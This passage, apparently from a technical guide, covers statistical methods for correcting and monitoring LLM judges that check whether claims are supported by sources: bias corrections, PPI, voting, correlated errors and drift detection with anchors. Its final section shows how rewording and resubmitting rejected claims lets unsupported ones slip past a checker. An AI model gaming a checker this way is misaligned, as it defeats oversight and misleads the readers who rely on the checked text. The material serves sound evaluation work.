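true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Take the checker with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 24% that accepts 94.5% of claims:

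true rate = (0.945 + 0.24 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.24 − 1) = 0.185 / 0.20 = 92.5%

This is the right answer, but it depends on knowing the TPR almost exactly. If the TPR is actually 95%, the estimate becomes 97.4%, and if it is 94%, the estimate is an impossible 102.8%. The formula divides by Youden's J, which is only 0.20 here, so one point of error in the TPR moves the estimate by about five points. Even a test with 925 supported claims gave a 95% interval of 94.5% to 97.1% for the TPR, so the estimated true rate could be anywhere from 88% to 100%.

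Errors in the TNR matter much less in this case because few claims are unsupported. If the TNR were 34% instead of 24%, the estimate would be 95%.

### How many labels a correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. Its raw positive rate is correct when the true rate is 75%, too high when the true rate is lower, and too low when it is higher.

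They also give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the TPR and TNR. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this standard error:

SE = (1/J) × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n_u + b² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n_s )

Here p is the observed rate, b is the corrected rate and n is the number of claims that only the checker has judged. The last two terms depend on n_u and n_s, the numbers of unsupported and supported claims with human labels. Running the checker on more claims shrinks only the first term.

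In simulations with the same TPR and TNR, 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near 75%.

The interval can be very wide. Suppose the checker with a TNR of 24% has judged an unlimited number of claims, and people have labelled 1,000 others, 925 of them as supported. The corrected rate is 92.5%, plus or minus 6.9 points. But if the 1,000 labelled claims are a random sample of the same text, the labels alone give the same estimate to within 1.6 points, so the developer would do better to use only the labels.

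Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and above about 94% when it is 92.5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition at the rates they measured. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another preference benchmark, AlpacaEval. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for support checking.

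The mix of labelled claims also affects the width. For the example checker, 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims would give a margin of 8.1 points, while 850 supported and 150 unsupported would give 6.6. Most of the labels should go to supported claims because the TPR matters so much here, although someone who wants to know the TNR itself needs the opposite. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten claims of each kind as a pilot and then choosing the split with the formula

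n_u / n_s ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR) )

The formula assumes that both rates are close to 100%, so it is only a rough guide for this very lenient checker and gives about 200 unsupported claims instead of 150. A developer can only aim for a given split, because nobody knows whether a claim is supported until someone has labelled it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average without estimating the TPR or TNR. People label a random sample of the claims, and the developer measures the checker's pass-rate gap on that sample and subtracts it from the acceptance rate on all the other claims:

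true rate ≈ observed rate − pass-rate gap in the labelled sample

In the example, this is 94.5% − 2.0 points = 92.5%. Nothing is divided by J, so a weak checker does far less damage.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

true rate ≈ share supported in the sample + λ × (acceptance rate on the other claims − acceptance rate on the sample)

If the random sample contains unusually many claims that the checker accepts, it probably also contains unusually many supported claims, and the second term corrects for this. The weight λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts follow the labels. The method is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the checker when λ = 0. The best λ for the checker with a TNR of 24% is about 0.27.

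*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator if the labelled and unlabelled claims come from the same population. The table applies the paper's formulas to two checkers and shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled claims and unlimited checker verdicts.

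| Method | TPR 96%, TNR 24%, true rate 92.5% | TPR 95%, TNR 90%, true rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 | ±2.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.9 | ±1.8 |
| PPI | ±1.9 | ±1.6 |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 | ±1.5 |

With the better checker, PPI++ using 1,000 human labels matches what would take about 3,500 human labels without a checker. With the lenient checker, PPI++ saves only about 5% of the labels, and ordinary PPI is worse than not using the checker.

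Evaluators can also choose which claims to label. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, describes a variant that labels more of the claims on which the checker is uncertain. As with the hospital's oversampling of suspicious claims, the results must then be weighted to reflect the real mix of claims.

For a single system, PPI++ therefore needs fewer labels. When a developer compares several systems, the Rogan-Gladen estimator can need fewer, because it can reuse a single measurement of the TPR and TNR, while PPI needs new labels for each system. With the better checker in the table, PPI++ would need about 720 labels per system to match the Rogan-Gladen margin of 1.8 points. For five systems with similar true rates, PPI++ would need 3,600 labels in total, compared with 1,000 for the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

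Reusing old labels with PPI can give a badly wrong estimate because the pass-rate gap depends on the base rate. Suppose the lenient checker keeps its TPR of 96% and TNR of 24%, but only 50% of a new system's claims are supported. The checker then accepts 86% of all the system's claims. Subtracting the old gap of 2 points gives 84%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 50%.

### When the error rates do not carry over

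The Rogan-Gladen estimator is right in that example only because the TPR and TNR stay the same. They may well change, since a new system can make errors that are harder to detect. (They can also change because someone has updated the checker.)

Suppose a hospital measures a checker's TPR as 95% and its TNR as 90% on leaflets from one language model. It then switches to a newer model whose errors are subtler, so the TNR falls to 50%, and uses the old rates to correct both results:

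| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Checker's TNR | 90% | 50% |
| Observed rate | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| Rate corrected with TPR 95% and TNR 90% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

The new model's share of unsupported claims is twice the old model's, but after correction the new model looks almost as good. More labels for the old model would not help, because the checker's error rates on that model's claims were already exact.

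Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If b is the new system's true rate, and ΔTPR and ΔTNR are the new rates minus the old ones, then in large samples

error = (b × ΔTPR − (1 − b) × ΔTNR) / J_old

For the hospital this is (0 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.85, or 9.4 points. If the checker was less accurate on the old system, J_old is smaller and any change is magnified more.

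He also found a severe case with real models. Two small language models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark with an answer key, so their true accuracies were known. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

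| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates measured on Qwen | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

The raw rates ranked the models in the wrong order, and the Rogan-Gladen correction made the difference much larger, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points. Using Gemma's own error rates for Gemma didn't make the method work. J was only 0.09 for that model, and the interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ got the order right but overstated the difference, and its interval (6 to 24 points) narrowly excluded the true value.

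Judging reasoning without a source is a different task from support checking, and a judge this weak is an extreme case. But a modest change in the judge's J between two systems can also matter when their accuracy is close. On maths questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that chance could explain. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

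Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer should not use the same error rates for both systems. If it includes zero, the rates may still differ, as in the maths example. This check also uses some of the labels that sharing error rates was supposed to save.

### Majority votes and vetoes

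Even a perfect correction doesn't change any individual verdict. In the example with 1,000 claims, the corrected count of supported claims is 925, but the 945 claims the checker accepted still include 57 unsupported ones, and nobody knows which they are. A filter or an editor needs better verdicts on each claim. Many developers therefore run several checkers and combine their verdicts by vote.

A majority vote helps if each checker is usually right, but makes errors more frequent if each is usually wrong. Suppose three checkers each reject 80% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent. The majority will reject 89.6% of those claims. If each checker rejects only 24%, the majority will reject 14.5%.

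This is probably part of the reason majority voting failed in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, where the typical judge had a TNR below 25%. A majority vote of the 14 judges had a TNR of only 19.2%. Another problem was that about 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, mostly because of formatting errors. A piece of feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. After repairs cut the missing verdicts to 3.5%, the largest error in any system's estimated share of valid feedback fell from 14.8 points to 4.8.

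The minority veto works better. It rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing votes had little effect because only rejections count. The threshold of four came from the human labels, so a developer with a different task would need labelled data to choose a new one.

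The veto is much better at estimating the overall share of valid feedback than at judging single items. It still accepts 69% of the invalid feedback, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when about 94% of items are valid, which is close to the real share (about 92.5%). If only half of the feedback had been valid and the error rates had stayed the same, the veto would have accepted 82% of it.

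A stricter veto would soon reject a lot of valid feedback. If any one judge could reject an item, the rule would reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, since all the judges agreed on only about 58% of it. Its TNR would still be at most about 74%, because all 14 judges accepted the same 26% or so of the invalid items.

### Correcting many judges at once

Jain and colleagues also tried a regression to correct each system's average. Each of the 14 judges had rated feedback from all 14 language models, giving 196 acceptance rates. The regression assumes that the model's true share of valid feedback and the judge's TPR and TNR determine each rate, as in the Rogan-Gladen formula. It searches for the 42 unknowns (14 true shares, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs) that best reproduce the 196 rates. Without human labels it did badly, with a largest error of 15.8 points, because a high acceptance rate could mean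 either good feedback or a lenient judge.

Human labels for some of the models' feedback resolve this ambiguity. The regression penalises estimates that differ from the labels, weighting the TNR ten times as heavily as the TPR. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression was about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five models cut its largest error to 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point error is weaker evidence than it seems because only six models had human labels, so calibrating on five left one to test. It is an average over six such tests, while the veto's 2.8 points are the worst result among all six models. The models were also very similar, with five of the six true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Estimating each model's share as the average of the other five, without using any judge, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves this error, but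 it needs thousands of human labels and assumes that each judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model.

### Judges that fail on the same items

Voting works best when checkers fail on different claims. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using natural language inference (NLI), a task close to support checking. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 MNLI pairs, each of which had labels from 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair.

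He summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges had been independent, with the same error rates, their majority would have been right on about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate their reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting across four datasets. Judges from different companies weren't independent either. The most strongly correlated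 pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures may overstate the problem for support checkers. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. The use of three labels may also inflate the error count. On pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction". When the gold label was "neutral", that answer would not be an error for a support checker that merges the two labels.

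Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors among ten judges, with an average correlation of 0.21. This makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, a test that ignored the shared errors found a significant difference, but a test that accounted for them did not.

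Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different type of model makes different mistakes from LLM judges. They used Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. They then gave three recent LLM judges the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of this type, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%. Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels, because human raters had disagreed on most of the Jev items that had more than one rater.

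A simulated system that passed Jev's least confident verdicts to an LLM judge was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. Taking the median verdict of several judges did no better.

A developer who wants to add a second checker should therefore test it on labelled claims that the first checker accepted, to see whether it catches the first one's mistakes. If the first checker accepted 60 unsupported claims and the second rejects only five of them, the second adds little, however accurate it is overall. The developer also has to count how many supported claims in the set the second checker rejects. For numerical claims, a fixed program like the one in *From Prose to Properties* may be a better second checker than another language model.

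## How can one tell that a checker has changed over time?

A correction based on a checker's measured TPR and TNR will be wrong if those rates later change. If another company hosts the checker, that company can replace the model without telling anyone. The claims being checked and the labelers' standards can also change. An overall score may look the same in all three cases.

### Four changes that look alike

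Suppose a hospital's checker has a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%, and 90% of the leaflet claims it judges are supported. It then accepts 86.5% of them. Each week reviewers label a sample of the same claims, and a dashboard displays the pass-rate gap, which is −3.5 points. One week the gap moves to about −1.5 points. This looks like an improvement, but any of the following could have caused it:

| Change | Example that moves the gap to about −1.5 | How to test for it |
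|---|---|---|
| New model version | The false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 30% | Run the checker again on old claims |
| Edited prompt or threshold | The same rise, after someone softens an instruction | Run it on old claims with both the old and the new prompt |
| New kind of claim or source | The share of supported claims falls from 90% to 77% | Label a random sample of the new claims |
| Shift in the human standard | Reviewers reject 2% of claims that they would once have accepted | Have reviewers relabel old claims without seeing the old labels |

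Plotting the checker's and the reviewers' acceptance rates separately would help, because the reviewers' rate falls only in the last two cases. The plots would not distinguish a new model from an edited prompt, and several things may change in the same week.

The old claims in the table are an anchor set. The claims and their human labels stay fixed, and the checker judges the claims again at intervals. If its verdicts change by more than they normally vary between runs, the checker must have changed.

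### Was it the model or the prompt?

Detecting a change in a checker takes good records. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that when a score moves after someone replaces an LLM judge, accuracy alone can't explain the move. The new judge may be more capable or differently biased, or the program that reads its output may handle that output differently.

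The last possibility arose in one of their own experiments, in which pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. For one pair, the final verdict was 32 points more accurate than the first-round verdict. But the program had counted every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and had not saved the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Similarly, if a program counted a support checker's unreadable verdicts as "supported", formatting errors would make the checker look lenient. A useful log therefore includes the raw output and the rule for unreadable verdicts, along with the exact model version, prompt, settings and threshold.

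With those records, a developer can vary the model and the prompt separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example. Its FACTS Grounding test uses LLM judges to decide whether a document supports everything in a long answer. For the second version of the test, the developers replaced the judges and slightly modified the prompt. They compared the options on the same 320 answers, which people had already rated. The TNRs below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

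| Judge | Original prompt: TPR | Original prompt: TNR | Modified prompt: TPR | Modified prompt: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 15% | 93% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 34% | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 28% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 34% | 95% | 10% |

With the original prompt, moving from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro more than doubled the TNR, but accuracy only went from 80.9% to 80.0%. About 79% of the answers were supported, so a small drop in accuracy on those offset a large gain on the unsupported ones. The modified prompt made GPT-5 much stricter but Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, so a developer can't assume that a prompt edit that works on one model will work on its replacement. Only 68 of the answers were unsupported, so each TNR is uncertain by up to about 12 points either way.

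A change in a checker may also be an improvement. *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara's announcement of a new version of its support checker, describes a film summary that names a director and two writers who don't appear in the source. The first open version of the checker gave the summary 0.98 out of 1, and version 2.1 gave it 0.26. A customer who tracked average scores across that upgrade would have seen some summaries score lower although their text hadn't changed.

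Vectara also found that the precision and recall of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges had nearly swapped since an earlier paper used the same prompt template. It suspects that OpenAI updated the models. This is weak evidence of an unannounced change, because Vectara sells a competing checker and reports no test of its explanation.

### Newer judges are not always stricter

Developers often expect a newer model to be a harsher judge. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a preregistered study, so they fixed their methods and analysis before seeing the results. They used three pairs of open-weight models so that they could keep exact copies of both versions in each pair. The models scored machine-learning research proposals from a fixed collection of 348, which human reviewers had scored for soundness. Of these, 48 served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary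 proposals.

The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The last column gives the distance between the clean and flawed anchors under the old and new versions.

| Change of version | Anchors | Other proposals | Clean versus flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
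| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |

The Qwen result is the clearest. Gemma's shift is only suggestive, because it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the interval for the other proposals includes zero. Mistral-Small's average is misleading because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing good ones from bad ones.

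In two further comparisons, both of commercial models, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model. Five comparisons are too few to establish what usually happens, but they show that newer judges are not always stricter.

A newer version might score differently because it has more information about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD on average, and lists of irrelevant facts reduced it by at least as much. Zhang and Yang deliberately left most of the defects noted by human reviewers out of the relevant lists, so lists written by experts might have had more effect.

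### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item x as

score = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these parts, and the remedy depends on which part changed.

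| What fails | What changes | What a tester sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b | All scores move together and the ranking stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |
| Order | w | Some items change places | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
| Resolution | g | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |

A pure change of origin shifts all of a support checker's numerical scores by the same amount, so the developer can repair it by moving the threshold. If every score rises by 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.1 restores the old verdicts. Moving the threshold can't repair a change in the order of the scores, because two claims that used to have the same score may now have different ones.

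Gemma changed in this second way. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated ones. These shifts largely cancelled out in the average.

Mistral-Small 3.2's scores separated the proposals less well than the old version's did, though the model still seemed to process their content. It wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones. Paraphrasing the instructions restored some of the spread in its scores. On 48 code reviews, the new version was more lenient than the old one but could still tell good code from bad. A test on one task and prompt may therefore miss a failure that appears with another task or prompt.

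An LLM judge that outputs only yes or no gives a tester much less information, because a change in its overall strictness and a change in how it ranks claims both appear only as different verdicts. It also has no score to recalibrate, but the developer can adjust the prompt or measure the true positive and true negative rates again. A judge that now outputs yes for nearly every claim is not worth repairing.

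### An audit before the switch

When a provider announces a new version, a developer can test it before relying on it. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judges, with anchors that include both clean and flawed items. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new version lost resolution? It has if more than half of its scores are identical, or if the clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart.
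2. Has the ranking changed by more than it does when the same version scores the items twice?
3. Do the two versions disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the items?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the developer rejects the new version. If the answer to the second is yes, the developer either rescores everything or keeps the old version. If only the third answer is yes, the developer recalibrates.

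An LLM judge is inconsistent even when nobody has changed it. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5 as the judge, 37% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% were replaced by others. When each version scored the same proposals again, 24% to 29% of its own top group changed. Zhang and Yang attribute about 12 percentage points of the turnover to the new version. A developer who had each version judge each anchor only once would mistake much of the ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the upgrade.

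The thresholds are less well tested than the measurements. Zhang and Yang finalized them after seeing much of the data, then applied the first and third to the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs, using 288 calls for each pair. Both audits indicated that recalibration was needed. When they rescored 220 other proposals with the OpenAI pair, the two versions disagreed on 33%, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

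The second question had no such independent test and may be too sensitive. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the two Qwen versions agreed with each other at 0.61, while each agreed with itself at 0.68 and 0.70 respectively. Under the written rule, Qwen would need full rescoring, although the study treats the difference between versions mainly as a change of origin.

### Catching a silent change

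An audit before the switch is impossible if the switch is unannounced. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor for this situation. A cheap judge scores every output of a product, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when quality appears to fall. But the alarm can also go off because a judge has become harsher, even if the product hasn't changed.

He mixes anchors, a fixed set of items with human labels, into the stream. In the main set-up, the strong judge scores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random, after every five ordinary items. A second test compares the current gap between the judge's scores and the human labels with the gap at the start. Because the anchors never change, a decline in the product's quality can't affect these scores.

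The rule for assigning blame depends on when the two alarms go off. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within W items after the product alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the product alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the rule attributes the change to the product. The waiting period of W items is necessary because a harsher judge can trigger the product alarm before it has scored enough anchors to trigger the anchor alarm.

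Li ran the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 items, drawn from about 1,500 human-rated chatbot answers, with the change at item 300. In one test, the strong judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected this change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. Detection took a median of about 500 items, or roughly 100 anchor judgements. With only 50 anchors and one anchor judgement every 20 items, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

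That result barely tests the rule for assigning blame, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off. A harder test used the same judge model with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. With a W of 300 items, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. With a W of 50, it did so in 91.

In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and the rule still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. When there is an alarm about the judge, the product may therefore also have become worse, and nobody should trust the product scores until someone has recalibrated the judge.

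Li also tried what he describes as standard industry practice, which is to run a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors after each new anchor. A z-test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so at least one false alarm becomes much more likely over hundreds of tests. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's own test.

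Neither study tested source support. Zhang and Yang had judges score proposals, and Li used ratings of chatbot answers and, in a second set of experiments, summaries. One of the scales for summaries was accuracy, which is fairly close to support. Both changes of judge affected accuracy scores less than scores on the other three scales, so a support checker might need more anchors than these results suggest.

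### A betting test for a support checker

Li averages the judge's gap over all anchors, but a support checker needs separate tallies for supported and unsupported ones. For example, a checker tested on 100 anchors of each kind might at first accept 95 supported and 10 unsupported anchors, and later accept 85 and 20. Its errors rise from 15 to 35, but it accepts 105 anchors both times, so the average gap is the same.

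His test works like a series of bets that the checker has changed. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the unsupported anchors at the start. The evidence for a change starts at 1. Each time, the tester draws an unsupported anchor at random, runs the checker on it, and multiplies the evidence by 2.8 after a false acceptance or by 0.8 after a correct rejection. The test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

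This is how the evidence could grow if the false acceptance rate rose to 30% just as the test began:

| Unsupported anchors judged | False acceptances so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 13 | 4 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 5 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 6 | 21.2 |

The last value is 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴. At a 30% rate, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

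per anchor. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 20 unsupported anchors. Luck makes a big difference in any one run, and three false acceptances in a row would be enough.

If the rate is still 10%, the expected multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1

so the bets are fair. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets still has $1 on average, whenever they stop. Suppose they stop on reaching $20. If that happened with a probability above 5%, their average would be above $1, which is impossible. An unchanged checker therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, even if the tester looks at the result after every anchor for years. The rolling z-test has no such limit.

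Other multipliers come from the formula

multiplier = 1 + λ × (x − p₀)

where p₀ is the starting false acceptance rate, x is 1 for a false acceptance and 0 for a correct rejection, and λ is the size of the bet. Here λ is 2. The expected multiplier is 1 for any λ because x equals p₀ on average if nothing has changed. For supported anchors, x is 1 for a false rejection. With a starting false rejection rate of 5% and a λ of 4, the multipliers are 4.8 and 0.8.

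A developer would probably want to detect falls as well as rises in both error rates, because any change makes old corrections wrong. That takes four tests, and raising each test's alarm level from 20 to 80 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Detecting the rise to 30% would then take about 29 unsupported anchors.

### Choosing the bets and the baseline

Large bets are bad at detecting small changes. If the false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 15%, the multipliers 2.8 and 0.8 make the evidence shrink over time, so the alarm may never go off. Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.944 suit this case much better, but the evidence then takes about 245 anchors to reach 20.

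A long period without change also delays the alarm. If the first 50 unsupported anchors include the expected five false acceptances, the evidence falls to 0.0075. A rise to 30% would then take about 52 more anchors to detect instead of 20. Li reduces this delay by setting each bet from the earlier results, so the test bets little while the checker seems unchanged. A tester could also restart the test whenever the provider announces an update, although each new test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

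The 5% limit also holds only if the tester assumes the right starting rate. If the checker already accepted 15% of the unsupported anchors and the tester assumed 10%, the expected multiplier would be 1.1, and false alarms could be much more common. Li takes his baseline from the same 200 anchors that he later draws from, which removes sampling error. If an LLM judge gives different answers to the same question, the tester needs to run it several times on each anchor to measure the baseline well.

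### When reviewers change their standard

The people who set the labels may also change their minds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and reports it in nine practitioners who graded a language model's output to build automatic checks for it. The model's task was to pick out well-known people and things from tweets.

Some participants added criteria when they found a kind of mistake they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass an output if most of its items were proper nouns.

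The sessions lasted no more than 75 minutes, so they don't show how standards change over months. But the same thing could plausibly happen in support checking. A reviewer who sees hundreds of claims that each contain one small unsupported detail may start to accept them. Standards can also become stricter, as may have happened with one annotator in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study.

To detect this, a developer can mix some old claims, unmarked, into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers now reject more of them, the human standard has become stricter. Sometimes that is a good decision, for example when a hospital starts requiring a leaflet to state every limit on a drug's benefit. The developer then has to relabel all the anchors under the new rule and measure the checker's baseline again. Otherwise, the anchor results will measure how well the checker follows the old rule.

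### What anchors miss

Anchors can leak into a model's training data. In Zhang and Yang's study, Qwen 3.5 could identify 12% of the proposals it was tested on, and Qwen 3.6 could identify 29%. The newer version had probably seen more of the research, though this doesn't prove that the scores or labels were in the training data. Anchors need the same protection as any other test set. A developer can also add a few new anchors regularly and compare the results on the old and new ones.

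Even without leaks, anchors may overstate or understate a change. Gemma's shift was nearly three times as large on the anchors as on the other proposals, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was larger on the other proposals (0.73 SD, against 0.45 SD on the anchors). Deliberately altered claims are convenient as unsupported anchors, but they could exaggerate or hide a change in the same way, so an alarm is a reason to measure the TPR and TNR again on ordinary claims.

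A change that affects only one kind of claim can also go unnoticed. Suppose a tenth of the unsupported anchors contain wrong numbers, and the checker's false acceptance rate for those rises from 10% to 60%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 15%, which the test with multipliers of 2.8 and 0.8 would probably miss. Separate tallies for the most harmful errors would help, but each needs its own anchors and a higher alarm level.

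Finally, anchors can't reveal a change in the incoming claims. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on the answers of existing models have trouble with answers from newer ones, although the judges haven't changed. In the earlier example of a hospital that switched to a new leaflet model, the old anchors would still have given a TNR of 90% after the real figure had fallen to 50%. To detect the drop, the hospital would have to keep labelling random samples of new claims.

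## What happens when text is selected or trained to pass a checker?

Developers normally measure a checker's TNR on text collected without using the checker. That measurement poorly predicts the checker's TNR on text that a system resubmits until the checker accepts it, or that a model has learned to write for that checker, because the unsupported claims that remain are mostly ones the checker misses. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same input, its TNR on text it has already accepted is zero.

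### Submitting rejected claims again

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 claims for patient leaflets, 800 supported and 200 unsupported. The checker accepts 95% of supported claims (its TPR) and rejects 75% of unsupported ones (its TNR). In one pass, the checker accepts 760 supported claims and 50 unsupported ones, so about 6% of the accepted claims are unsupported.

Now suppose the model rewords each rejected claim without changing its meaning and resubmits it up to three times. If the checker's errors are independent across attempts, the totals are as follows.

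| Attempts allowed | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 50 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 798 | 88 | 9.9% |
| 3 | 800 | 116 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 800 | 137 | 14.6% |

After four attempts, about 15% of the accepted claims are unsupported. The checker still rejects 75% of the unsupported claims at each attempt, but an unsupported claim is now excluded only if it is rejected four times in a row, which happens to 32% of them (0.75⁴). The second attempt does recover 38 supported claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, but the third and fourth together add 2 supported claims and 49 unsupported ones.

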